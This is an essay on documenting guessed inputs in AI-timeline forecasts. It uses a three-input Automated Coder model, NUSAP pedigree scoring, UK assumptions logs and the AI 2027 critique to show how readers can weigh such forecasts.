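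## Showing readers which inputs were guessed

Readers can only tell how new evidence affects a forecast if they know what each input was based on before. For the three-input model, that information is spread across a blog post, its footnotes and several outside studies, but most of it fits in one table.

### The input table

A modeller can report guessed inputs in six steps:

1. List every input, including those fixed at a single value, and the main assumptions in the equations.
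2. For each one, give the central value, the range, the provenance, the evidence, and the name of the person who set it.
3. Where someone adjusted a number by judgement, show it before and after.
4. Show how far the forecast moves across each range.
5. Give the headline forecast under several rival sets of guesses.
6. Show the model's output separately from the adjusted forecast, and explain the difference.

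Here is the table for the three-input model as of August 2026. The ranges are the ones used earlier to test one input at a time, so they are not 90% ranges.

| | U, coding uplift now | D, doubling time | A, uplift at automation | Growth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central value | 2x | 5 months | 20x | Every doubling takes the same time |
| Range | 1.2x to 4x | 2 to 8 months | 10x to 100x | Each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the last |
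| Provenance | Mostly guessed | Adjusted | Guessed | Guessed |
| Evidence | METR's experiment, Anthropic's staff survey, Greenblatt's private estimate | Two Anthropic staff surveys with different samples | Output of the full AI Futures Model | Similar results from the full model |
| Value before judgement | None (sources give 1.04x to 4x) | 3.5 months | 32x | None |
| Set by | Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo, partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt | Kokotajlo | Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead |
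| Forecast across the range | 33 to 13 months | 8.5 to 34 months | 16 to 33 months | 18 to 25 months |

The last column is easy to forget because users don't type in a growth curve as a number. The row for values before judgement is probably the most useful to a critic, who can accept the evidence for D and still reject the 1.5-month adjustment based on judgement.

Step 5 needs a second table. Each value below is one that somebody has put forward or that the forecasters used at an earlier stage of their reasoning:

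| Guesses | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's values | 21 | May 2028 |
| D of 3.5 months, before his last adjustment | 15 | November 2027 |
| U of 1.75x, Greenblatt's published guess for research engineering | 23 | July 2028 |
| A of 32x, the full model's figure | 25 | September 2028 |
| Staff surveys at face value (U = 4, D = 2), with A of 32x | 7 | March 2027 |
| METR's returning developers (U = 1.2), with D of 5 months and A of 32x | 36 | August 2029 |

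A reader who sees only "May 2028" can't tell that the same equation gives dates more than two years apart for different input values that each have some support. As with ranges and weights, the modeller should choose the rival sets of values before calculating their dates.

### Scoring where a number came from

"Guessed" covers everything from a careful estimate to a number somebody made up because the model needed one. In 1990 the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz proposed a notation called NUSAP to distinguish these cases. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For D, the first three are 5, months, and 2 to 8. The assessment is a brief verdict on the number, such as "optimistic". The pedigree is a set of scores for how people produced the number.

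Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, score pedigree on four criteria:

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Large sample of direct measurements | Best available practice | Compared with independent measurements of the same quantity |
| 3 | Good measure | Small sample of direct measurements | Reliable and commonly accepted | Compared with independent measurements of a closely related quantity |
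| 2 | Well correlated | Modelled or derived data | Acceptable, with limited agreement on its reliability | Compared with measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess or rule of thumb | Preliminary, of unknown reliability | Weak or indirect |
| 0 | Not clearly related | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

The average score divided by four gives the number's strength, from 0 to 1.

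They tried this on the official estimate of how much solvent evaporates from paint in the Netherlands each year. National sales figures had strengths of 0.7 to 0.8, while experts' guesses of how much thinner painters add had strengths of 0.25 to 0.3. A Monte Carlo simulation put total emissions in 1998 at 52 kilotonnes, with a 95% range of plus or minus 15%. That result looks respectable, but a reader couldn't tell from it that several inputs were guesses.

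For the three-input model, one defensible scoring is:

| | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.44 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |

U and D get 2 for their empirical basis because Kokotajlo derived them partly from surveys and experiments, but 1 for method because he published no rule for combining the evidence. For validation, 2 seems high enough for U because its sources differ almost fourfold. On a strict reading it would get 3, since the matrix gives credit for comparing a number with independent measurements, whether or not they agree.

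Someone else could easily score any of these a point higher or lower. In a workshop on an energy model, van der Sluijs and colleagues had 19 experts discuss each input and then score it individually. They plotted the disagreement as error bars and did not ask for a consensus. A modeller working alone can at least publish the separate scores, since an average would hide that nobody has checked A against anything.

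Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005) describe four case studies in *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model-Based Environmental Assessment* and conclude that NUSAP works for complex models as well as simple ones. The evidence comes from people who helped develop the method. It shows that experts can produce the scores, but not that the scores help readers judge a model better.

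### Plotting pedigree against influence

An input with weak evidence matters little if the forecast hardly depends on it. An influential input may not be a concern if its evidence is strong, because its range then reflects real variation rather than ignorance. Van der Sluijs and colleagues therefore plot each input's influence on the vertical axis and the strength of its evidence on the horizontal axis, with strength falling from left to right. The inputs that most need work are at the top right.

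This plot uses the variance shares calculated earlier for the three-input model, which were 61% for D and about 16% each for U and A:

```
Share of variance
60% |                     D
    |
40% |
    |
20% |
    |                   U        A
 0% +------------------------------------
    1.0    0.8    0.6    0.4    0.2    0
        Strength (strong to weak)
```

D is the priority because it has the most influence and a fairly weak pedigree. In the paint study, the input that stood out on the plot was the assumed solvent content of imported paint, which few readers would have thought to question.

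A's low position depends on its range, which is also a guess. The calculation put (A − 1) within a factor of three of its central value. Widening that to a factor of five raises A's share from 16% to 28%, and at a factor of about 8.5 (a range for A of roughly 3x to 160x), A matters as much as D. The weaker an input's pedigree, the less a modeller should trust a narrow range for it. Van der Sluijs and colleagues add that a model may represent a poorly understood quantity badly, so a better model might be more sensitive to it.

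The safety model for a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which combined 286 smaller models, had this problem. Its range for how fast water seeps through the rock was 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the store, which implied a speed of about 3 metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the range. A sensitivity analysis within the original range could not have shown how much such fast flow mattered.

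Scoring every input in a large model takes a lot of time. The energy model had about 300 variables, so the team first used a sensitivity analysis and an interview with one of the modellers to choose 39, then sorted these into 18 groups for the experts. A developer of a model with 33 inputs could do the same, but should also score any input whose range is little more than a guess, even if its measured influence is small.

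### Assumptions logs

Unlike pedigree scores, the assumptions log that UK government analysts use records who is responsible for a number. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) defines the log in its current edition. The log describes each assumption, quantifies its effect and reliability, and records who made it, when and why, and who signed it off.

Sign-off is the step AI forecasts most often lack. In government, a governance group or stakeholder approves the assumptions, and someone independent of the analyst has to check the work. A small forecasting group could ask an outside critic to sign each row of its table, to confirm only that the evidence is what the modeller says it is. If a critic had done this for D, they would probably have asked why the two staff surveys used different samples, and the answer would have been in the main text instead of a footnote.

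The Government Analysis Function also suggests that data may need a "sunset date", after which analysts should refresh or review it. AI forecasts go out of date unusually fast. If AI's contribution to coding speed doubles every five months, a U of 2x in August 2026 becomes 3x by January 2027. Someone who runs the model in January without changing U gets a date of October 2028 instead of May 2028.

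Departments often rate assumptions by colour. A template called *Assumptions and caveats log* (2021) uses definitions from the Home Office:

| | Quality of the assumption | Impact of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Reliable and well understood or documented, up to recent validated data | Little or no effect on the results |
| Amber | Some evidence, such as a good source that is a few years old | A relevant effect, though not a critical one |
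| Red | Little evidence, such as an opinion | Changing it would drastically alter the results |

By these definitions, A is red for quality, and U and D are amber. Colours carry less information than pedigree scores, but anyone can assign them in a few minutes and readers can understand them at a glance.

*Quality Assurance*, guidance from the UK's energy department (DESNZ), tells analysts to log implicit assumptions too, such as the assumption that people make rational economic decisions. One implicit assumption in the three-input model is that a company could do without programmers once AI makes them fast enough. DESNZ also publishes a blank log in its *QA modelling* collection.

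DESNZ recommends reasonable changes that reflect each variable's distribution, but its general guideline of varying inputs by 5%, 10% and 20% either way suits guessed inputs poorly. For U, 20% either way covers 1.6x to 2.4x, while the evidence runs from 1.04x to 4x. The department's separate stress test, which changes inputs by 50% and 100%, is more revealing. Cutting U by 50% gives an uplift of 1x, meaning AI provides no help, and the model never reaches an Automated Coder.

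### Auditing the whole model

An input table can be complete and still belong to a model that answers the wrong question. Sensitivity auditing, which Andrea Saltelli and colleagues developed for models used in policy, extends the checks from the inputs to the reasons for building the model and the way people use it. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, set out seven rules. Applied to an AI forecast, they lead to questions like these:

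1. *Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics.* Does the model need 33 inputs, or does its size mainly make it harder to criticise?
2. *Adopt an "assumption hunting" attitude.* What would have to be true for the equations to hold, and has anyone written it down?
3. *Detect garbage in, garbage out.* Did the modeller narrow the ranges to get a usable forecast, or widen them to avoid being wrong?
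4. *Find sensitive assumptions before they find you.* Which guess would a hostile reader change first?
5. *Aim for transparency.* Can an outsider run the code and understand it?
6. *Do the right sums, not just the sums right.* Is the date of an Automated Coder what the reader needs to know, and whose concerns does the model leave out?
7. *Perform thorough, state-of-the-art uncertainty and sensitivity analyses.* Did the modeller vary the inputs together?

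The third rule catches errors that no list of inputs would reveal. Lo Piano and colleagues apply it to PISA, the international test that ranks countries by the skills of their 15-year-olds. The organisers publish a standard error for each country's score. But some countries had left out more than 5% of eligible pupils, the limit set by the test's designers, excluding groups such as recent immigrants. The standard error does not include the resulting bias, so it makes the rankings look more certain than they are.

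Lo Piano and colleagues acknowledge that the rules overlap. Applying them produces arguments instead of scores, and works best when someone other than the modeller asks the questions.

### The RE-Bench curve in AI 2027

The forecast behind *AI 2027* shows what can go wrong without an input table. Its write-up displayed the curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, although, as titotal discovered, the simulation used dates that the forecasters had set by hand. Those settings differed a lot from the curve:

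| Source of the date | 80% interval for a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Displayed curve | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland's setting | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic's setting | August 2025 to November 2026 |

A reader who trusted the curve would have thought the date was uncertain by about a year, but Lifland's interval was more than five years wide. Jurkovic's most likely date was in the second half of 2025, before the curve's interval began.

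titotal first called this the most clear-cut falsehood in the write-up, on the grounds that it never mentioned the hand-set dates. That was wrong. The dates were in a table in the RE-Bench section, though not in the summary table where titotal had looked. titotal added a correction and apologised for the word "falsehood", but maintained that the write-up implied that the fitted curve fed into the model.

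In their reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that they should have made clear that the forecasters had adjusted the dates for other factors. They blamed the problem on a lack of polish, not malice. Lifland defended the adjustment itself, saying he strongly favoured intuitive changes to the results of quantitative models. Both men also accepted that it might have been better to leave RE-Bench out of the model.

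A forecaster who thinks a fitted curve gives too narrow a range should use a wider one, and Lifland's wider range probably reflected the uncertainty more honestly. But readers saw the curve in a graph and his judgement only in a line of a table. A row reading "adjusted; fitted curve gives early 2026 to early 2027; Lifland uses September 2025 to January 2031" would have prevented most of the argument.

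A second graph, which showed AI's time horizon rising over time, caused similar confusion. People shared it widely as the prediction of *AI 2027*. In its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the timelines model had not produced the curve, which was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. He and Kokotajlo apologised and promised to fix the graph. Every graph in a forecast needs a label identifying it as data, a fit, model output or an illustration. The label should be part of the image because people share images without their captions.

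### Sliders and default settings

The AI Futures Project disclosed more with its December 2025 model. It called the inputs that had no data behind them "intuitive guesses", provided sliders to change them, and let readers load different forecasters' settings.

A general statement like that is better than nothing, but readers still can't tell which inputs are guesses. Ajeya Cotra was more specific in 2020, when she named algorithmic progress as the input she had researched least. Sliders let readers see what happens when an input changes, but a slider for a measured quantity looks the same as a slider for a guess. Colouring each slider by where its value came from would fix this with almost no effort.

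A website with sliders also has to show a default result, and many visitors will never see another. The AI Futures Project chose Lifland's settings as the default. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all implied that the displayed date was Kokotajlo's view. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was about four years later, in January 2035.

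The website had explained in its top left corner whose settings it was using. The AI Futures Project responded by making Kokotajlo's settings the default. That should prevent this mistake, but visitors can now just as easily take his date for the whole group's. Showing the forecasters' dates side by side, each labelled with a name, would be safer because anyone copying one would see the others.

Some newspaper articles also made the change look larger than it was by comparing different kinds of date. In April 2025, the forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. The articles compared 2027 with the new model's date at median inputs.

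In the three-input model, for example, with the illustrative ranges used earlier and independent inputs, the most likely arrival time is about 16 months away (December 2027), the median is 21 months (May 2028) and the average is about 23 months (July 2028). A journalist who compared last year's most likely date with this year's median could report a five-month delay even though the forecaster had not changed any inputs. A modeller should pick one of these measures for the headline, name it every time, and use the same one in the next update.

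### Keeping the adjusted forecast separate

Forecasters rarely adopt their model's output unchanged. The AI Futures Project shows its forecasters' adjusted forecasts beside the output, which lets readers see what judgement added:

| Forecast for an Automated Coder | Model output | Adjusted forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's median, December 2025 | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Possible mistakes in the model; shortage of data |
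| Lifland's 90th percentile, December 2025 | 2062 | 2085 | The same |
| Kokotajlo's median, August 2026 | December 2027 | November 2027 | Pace of progress relative to *AI 2027* |
| Halstead's chance by January 2030, August 2026 | 70% | 60% | The model seemed too confident |
| Halstead's chance by January 2035, August 2026 | Nearly 90% | 80% | The same |

Adjustments can also go in opposite directions for different milestones. In January 2026 Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than his model's, but his median for AGI was about 1.5 years earlier, because the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. A reader told only that Lifland was more cautious than the model would have misunderstood his AGI forecast.

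Publishing both numbers also lets readers check later whether the adjustments helped. In April 2025, the two versions of the *AI 2027* model gave Lifland medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. His own median was 2030, partly because he suspected that the model contained mistakes. It did, and correcting them moved the simpler version's median to November 2029, closer to his own. One success does not establish that Lifland adjusts well, but readers could not have seen it if he had published only one date.

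Forecasters should justify each adjustment by naming something the model leaves out. Otherwise they may count the same consideration twice, once when setting the inputs and again when changing the result. Kokotajlo's reason for his one-month change, the pace of progress relative to *AI 2027*, meets this standard fairly well because it was not an input to the model.

### Whether a disclaimer makes readers dismiss the model

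A reader of *AI 2027* complained that its forecast looked like an extrapolation of data but rested on intuitions. Lifland admitted that the write-up did not prominently disclose how much depended on debatable choices of inputs. He thought readers might have inferred this from the first graph, which showed three forecasts, because the one from the forecasting company FutureSearch had a median of 2032 rather than 2027 or 2028. He was considering a disclaimer but hesitated because people unfamiliar with this kind of forecasting might conclude that the model was useless. He added that he might be rationalising the choice he had already made.

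The worry has some basis. Laes and colleagues (2011) listed 30 calculation steps and assumptions behind an estimate of what a large nuclear accident would cost. Stakeholders who saw the assumptions found them implausible or contentious, so they largely rejected the model as a tool for policy. They may well have been right, in which case the disclosure helped them reject a bad model.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read facts about topics such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only a number, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal warning that the true figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly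 after verbal warnings.

That supports publishing ranges, but calling an input a guess is different because it describes the quality of the evidence. Schneider and colleagues (2021) tested such descriptions in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*. They showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevents infection. Some versions described the evidence as low quality, some described it as high quality, and some didn't mention quality.

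People who read that the evidence was low quality trusted the information 0.25 standard deviations less than those who read nothing about quality. This puts the average person in the first group at about the 40th percentile of the second. They also rated eye protection as 0.19 standard deviations less effective. Describing the evidence as high quality made no significant difference compared with saying nothing.

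Lifland was therefore probably right that a disclaimer would reduce trust, but the loss in this experiment was modest and far short of dismissal. The result for high-quality evidence is also a reason to include the disclaimer. People who saw no label reacted much as if the evidence were good, so readers are likely to trust the guesses too much if a modeller leaves it out.

Neither study tested forecasts, and both concerned quantities that researchers can measure at least roughly. Readers may react more strongly when they learn that nobody could have measured an input, or less strongly because they expect forecasts to be speculative. The AI Futures Project could find out by showing visitors to its website randomly chosen versions of the page and asking them how likely an Automated Coder is by 2030 and which input they trust least.

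Until someone runs that test, the best option is a specific disclaimer with numbers, placed next to the headline. For the three-input model it could read: "The uplift at which coding counts as automated is a guess. Values from 10x to 100x give dates from December 2027 to May 2029." Readers can then see which input was guessed and how much the date changes across that range. A general warning such as "these results are highly uncertain" gives them no reason to trust any part of the model more than another.

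## Deciding how much weight to give the forecast

A good disclaimer identifies the guessed inputs, but readers still have to decide how much a date such as May 2028 should change their beliefs. Although nobody disputes the arithmetic, the date depends on guessed inputs, which makes it closer to an expert's opinion than to a measurement.

A reader can use Bayes' rule to weigh an opinion. Suppose the reader puts the chance of an Automated Coder before 2029 at 10%, then sees the forecast of May 2028. The reader then estimates how likely these forecasters were to publish such an early date if the milestone will arrive by then, and how likely if it won't. If the estimates are 80% and 40%, the forecast doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, and the reader's probability rises to 18%. With 80% and 16%, it rises to 36%. If the forecasters would have published an early date either way, it stays at 10%.

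Much of the argument about *AI 2027* is about that last possibility.

### The case for ignoring the model

After reviewing the technical faults of the *AI 2027* timelines model, titotal concluded that there is nothing wrong with making "shoddy toy models", but objected to people treating them as rigorous research, promoting them on podcasts and making life decisions because of them. A casual reader who sees data, graphs and code will assume that the forecast follows from strong evidence, but titotal thought it did not.

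A commenter on the critique suspected that the forecasters had tuned the technical details to support their intuitions. The commenter thought forecasters "might as well draw the graph by hand" if they choose the curve, pick whatever values feel right, and get a result that is very sensitive to small changes. The commenter still gave the intuitions some weight because the forecasters had a good record, but considered them a completely different kind of evidence from a trend backed by data.

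A close match with past data is not enough reason to trust a forecast. Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that before believing a theory with adjustable numbers, people also need to know which results it could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether it could have fitted any plausible outcome. titotal counted nine adjustable numbers in the full *AI 2027* time horizon curve, and there were only 11 data points.

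The same suspicion came up about Cotra's biological anchors forecast. Astral Codex Ten blamed its late date mainly on one badly estimated input, the speed of algorithmic progress. A reader suggested that social pressure might have more or less fixed the date in advance, so if Cotra had estimated that input correctly, she might have changed others to keep a reasonable-sounding date. The reader attributed this to the motivated reasoning that most people engage in, not to deceit.

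Scott Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom, because only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, and that her date would still have been far too late if she had adjusted the study's rate up instead of down. But the simple formula used earlier for her forecast suggests that she had more freedom. She doubled the study's halving time from 16 months to about 32. If she had cut it to 8 months, algorithms would have improved about 2.8x a year, and the time needed to close the gap would have fallen from 22 years to 13.

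So one adjustment could move the date by nine years. Cotra gave technical reasons for the direction she chose. Nothing shows that she had a date in mind, but an outsider can't rule that out.

### The forecasters' defence

Lifland agreed that the number of free inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast, and said he had probably tuned them to some extent without meaning to. But he and Kokotajlo argued that nobody can forecast AGI from data alone, because some highly relevant factors have no data yet.

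titotal's own post gives some support to this. It offers no alternative model, but titotal was confident that a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves itself without needing more computing power, would not work. Another commenter had to ask whether titotal had written up the argument for this anywhere. Critics of *AI 2027* could look for errors in its code and inputs because the forecasters had published them.

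In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz thought titotal was largely holding the model to the standards of physics. He argued that people have to make decisions about AI whether or not a model meets those standards, and that most other claims about AI's future fail much faster under scrutiny. When the economist Tyler Cowen took the critique as proof that warnings about AI need traditional peer review, Mowshowitz replied that titotal's post was the peer review.

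titotal's review was thorough but late. titotal had planned to ignore the forecast and wait for its predictions to fail, but decided to review it because it kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. A less popular model with the same faults might never have received a careful review.

### Whether the model changed its authors' minds

Lifland also said that building the model had changed his beliefs and Kokotajlo's. If so, they weren't simply reproducing a date they had already chosen. Lifland's record of his median for AGI supports him:

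| Date | Lifland's median for AGI | Reasons he gave |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | Results from two versions of the *AI 2027* model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |

In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his own median to 2028, in significant part because of the model. That December, he noticed that his intuitions pointed to an earlier date than the new AI Futures Model did. He decided that his intuitions were probably wrong and mostly went with the model.

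The new model moved the group's median for full coding automation 3 to 5 years later. With Lifland's central values, and compared with the faster time horizon curve in the old model, the difference was about 5 years:

| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |
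| New values for other inputs | 1 year |

About 0.6 years of the change in the last row came from a new observation that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland expected. Most of the rest came from better modelling. For example, the old equations did not account for further research gains getting harder to find.

The forecasters published a model that moved their own date by years, which is good evidence against the charge that they had fixed the answer in advance. But it also shows that the original date was weak evidence, because better equations were enough to move it that far.

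The new date was not necessarily more accurate. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought that even a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the December 2025 model had shifted their forecasts in the wrong direction.

### How far to update

Alexander advises looking for any source of information, including forecasts that are probably wrong in places, and giving each one little weight. He uses them to make small updates that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty. He also warns against finding a flaw in a forecast and concluding that nothing unusual will happen. Cotra's main error made her date too late, so readers who dismissed her forecast were wrong to relax.

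In the earlier example, moving from 10% to 18% would be a small update of this kind. To move from 10% to 50%, the reader would have to think the forecasters were nine times as likely to publish an early date if it was right as if it was wrong. No long-range AI forecaster has a record that justifies a ratio that high. A reader who starts without a settled view can reasonably move further.

### When several methods agree

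In August 2026, Kokotajlo used three methods to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, based on coding uplift, revenue and time horizon. He guessed the inputs without working out the resulting dates in his head, and all three methods gave basically the same date. He also compared progress with *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. He took the agreement between the three methods as some reason to be somewhat more confident, though it could have seemed to justify a larger update.

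The three answers had a lot in common, although he described them as independent. The same person guessed the inputs for all three, and each method only set how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The AI Futures Project then used the same model, with the same projections of computing power and staff, to turn each requirement into a date. The comparison with *AI 2027* was not fully separate either, because Kokotajlo had helped write the scenario and the metrics for grading it included revenue and uplift.

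Shared assumptions make methods agree more closely while making their agreement less informative. Suppose that each of three methods typically misses the true date by 12 months (one standard deviation):

| Correlation between the methods' errors | Typical gap between two methods | Typical error of the average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 months | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 10 months |
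| 0.8 | 8 months | 11 months |

With a correlation of 0.8, the dates are close together, but averaging them is hardly better than using one method. A reader who sees only the small gap between the dates can't tell whether the methods are accurate or share the same errors.

Fast growth also makes agreement easier. Suppose the leading AI company earns $65 billion a year and its revenue grows 6x a year. An Automated Coder arrives in about 10 months if it corresponds to revenue of $300 billion, and in about 23 months if it corresponds to $2 trillion. The two guesses differ almost sevenfold, but the dates are only 13 months apart. If growth continues, this is a strength because the threshold matters less. But all three methods extend recent growth, so a slowdown could make them all wrong at once.

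Two people's forecasts from the same model differed more than one person's forecasts from three methods. In August, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI forecasts had not converged, even though Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The AGI forecasts also depend on other inputs, but the persistent difference suggests that who sets the inputs matters a great deal.

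The AI Futures Project claimed that the three methods agreed, but acknowledged in a footnote that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, even though they had mostly tried not to look at results first.

The speed-up the forecasters inferred from METR's November estimate fell in the top 4% of Kokotajlo's August distribution, so his range was probably too narrow even with the three methods combined.

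Agreement between the methods would be stronger evidence if different people built each one with different equations. They should also decide beforehand how large a gap between the dates would count as disagreement.

### Making it harder to tune the answer

Readers can rarely tell whether a forecaster tuned the inputs, and guessing at motives doesn't help much. Forecasters can make it easier to tell by following a procedure.

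Forecasters should set every input before the first run and save the values, ranges and curve weights in a dated file. Somebody will still have to look at the output to find bugs. To keep the results from influencing the inputs, a colleague can add the same secret number of months to every date in the output until the inputs are final. The forecasters can then check whether the model behaves sensibly without learning what date it gives.

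After the first run, forecasters should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the date. A useful log separates new data, corrected mistakes and changes of mind. It should also keep the first result, even if it was embarrassing. Forecasters tend to search harder for mistakes when a date surprises them, so mistakes that lead to the expected date are more likely to go unnoticed. If the log contains several changes of mind in one direction, and none after the date looked normal, readers have reason to be suspicious.

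Having different people set different inputs also helps, because someone who controls only one of them can't easily steer the date. Here are three invented forecasters using the three-input model:

| Forecaster | U | D | A | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects fast progress | 2.2x | 4 months | 16x | 15 months |
| In between | 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months |
| Expects slow progress | 1.8x | 6 months | 25x | 29 months |

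The six ways to take one input from each person give dates between 18 and 24 months away. The narrower spread helps in choosing a central estimate, but it hides how much the forecasters disagree, so they should still publish their three original forecasts.

### Ten minutes with a forecast

A reader with ten minutes can check a forecast in this order:

1. *Find out what the date means.* It might be a median or a most likely year, and a model's output or an adjusted forecast. It might also assume that nobody slows AI down. The AI Futures Project only settled this last point in August 2026. Its documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming the opposite.
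2. *Find the two or three inputs that affect the date most, and see where they came from.* If the forecaster doesn't explain this, treat the date as one person's opinion.
3. *Replace the most influential guess with a value that a critic would choose.* Use the model's sliders if it has them, or look for a published sensitivity analysis.
4. *Look for the date under a different curve.* If there is none, assume that the true uncertainty is wider than the stated range.
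5. *Ask what the model could have got wrong.* Look for a past trend that it had to reproduce, or a prediction that somebody has since checked.
6. *Look for a record of when the forecasters set the inputs and what they changed later.*
7. *If several methods or people agree, count the separate sources.* Three methods with inputs from one person are closer to one source than to three.
8. *Search for a critique by an outsider, and see what the forecasters did about it.*

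The first three checks matter most, so a reader short on time can stop after those. The three-input model does fairly well on the first four checks but badly on the fifth, because D started from only two staff surveys, and an exponential curve can pass through any two increasing points.

### Decisions that can rest on a weak model

titotal advises people to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that could backfire badly if they turn out to be wrong. A reply to the critique, *The practical value of flawed models*, objects that doing nothing is also a bet. Somebody who keeps their present plans is acting on an unstated model in which AI changes little. The reply adds that extreme uncertainty should itself include a real chance of AGI within a lifetime, so most people are doing too little.

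Wide uncertainty is a good argument for preparing, but that argument makes the *AI 2027* model less important. If the uncertainty is enough to justify a precaution, we don't need a model that gives a particular year to justify it.

If an action gains b when AI arrives early and loses c when it doesn't, it is worth taking when the chance of an early arrival is above c/(b + c). That threshold is 10% for a precaution that gains 9 or loses 1, and 90% for a gamble that gains 1 or loses 9. A rough model may be enough to justify the precaution if most rival sets of guesses give a chance well above 10%, but no current model could justify the gamble.

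The reply defends people who save less for a few years, delay having children, or drop out of a computer science degree to work on AI safety, on the grounds that none of this does irreversible damage. The degree is the best example, because a capable student can usually go back, but delaying children is not always reversible. The reply does describe draining one's life savings as worrying.

Decisions about AI policy are harder because a compromise may work badly no matter when AGI arrives. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state policy or work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might first spend a decade building expertise. Even rough evidence about the odds is valuable, as the reply argues, but a false alarm could damage the credibility of whoever raised it. Because these decisions depend on when AGI arrives, they need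 a better model than general precautions do.

| Decision | Checks the forecast should pass |
|---|---|
| Following the evidence or writing a contingency plan | The first, since an early date only has to be possible |
| A reversible step, such as a year of AI safety work | The first three, with most rival guesses above the required probability |
| Choosing between a plan for early AGI and a plan for late AGI | The first six, with the same choice under each plausible curve |
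| A step that nobody can undo, such as spending all one's savings | No current forecast is enough by itself |

People making multi-year plans should also expect the forecast to change. *Q1 2026 timelines update* and the August forecast together moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder about two years earlier. A plan that would fail if the date moved by two years needs stronger support than this kind of model can give.
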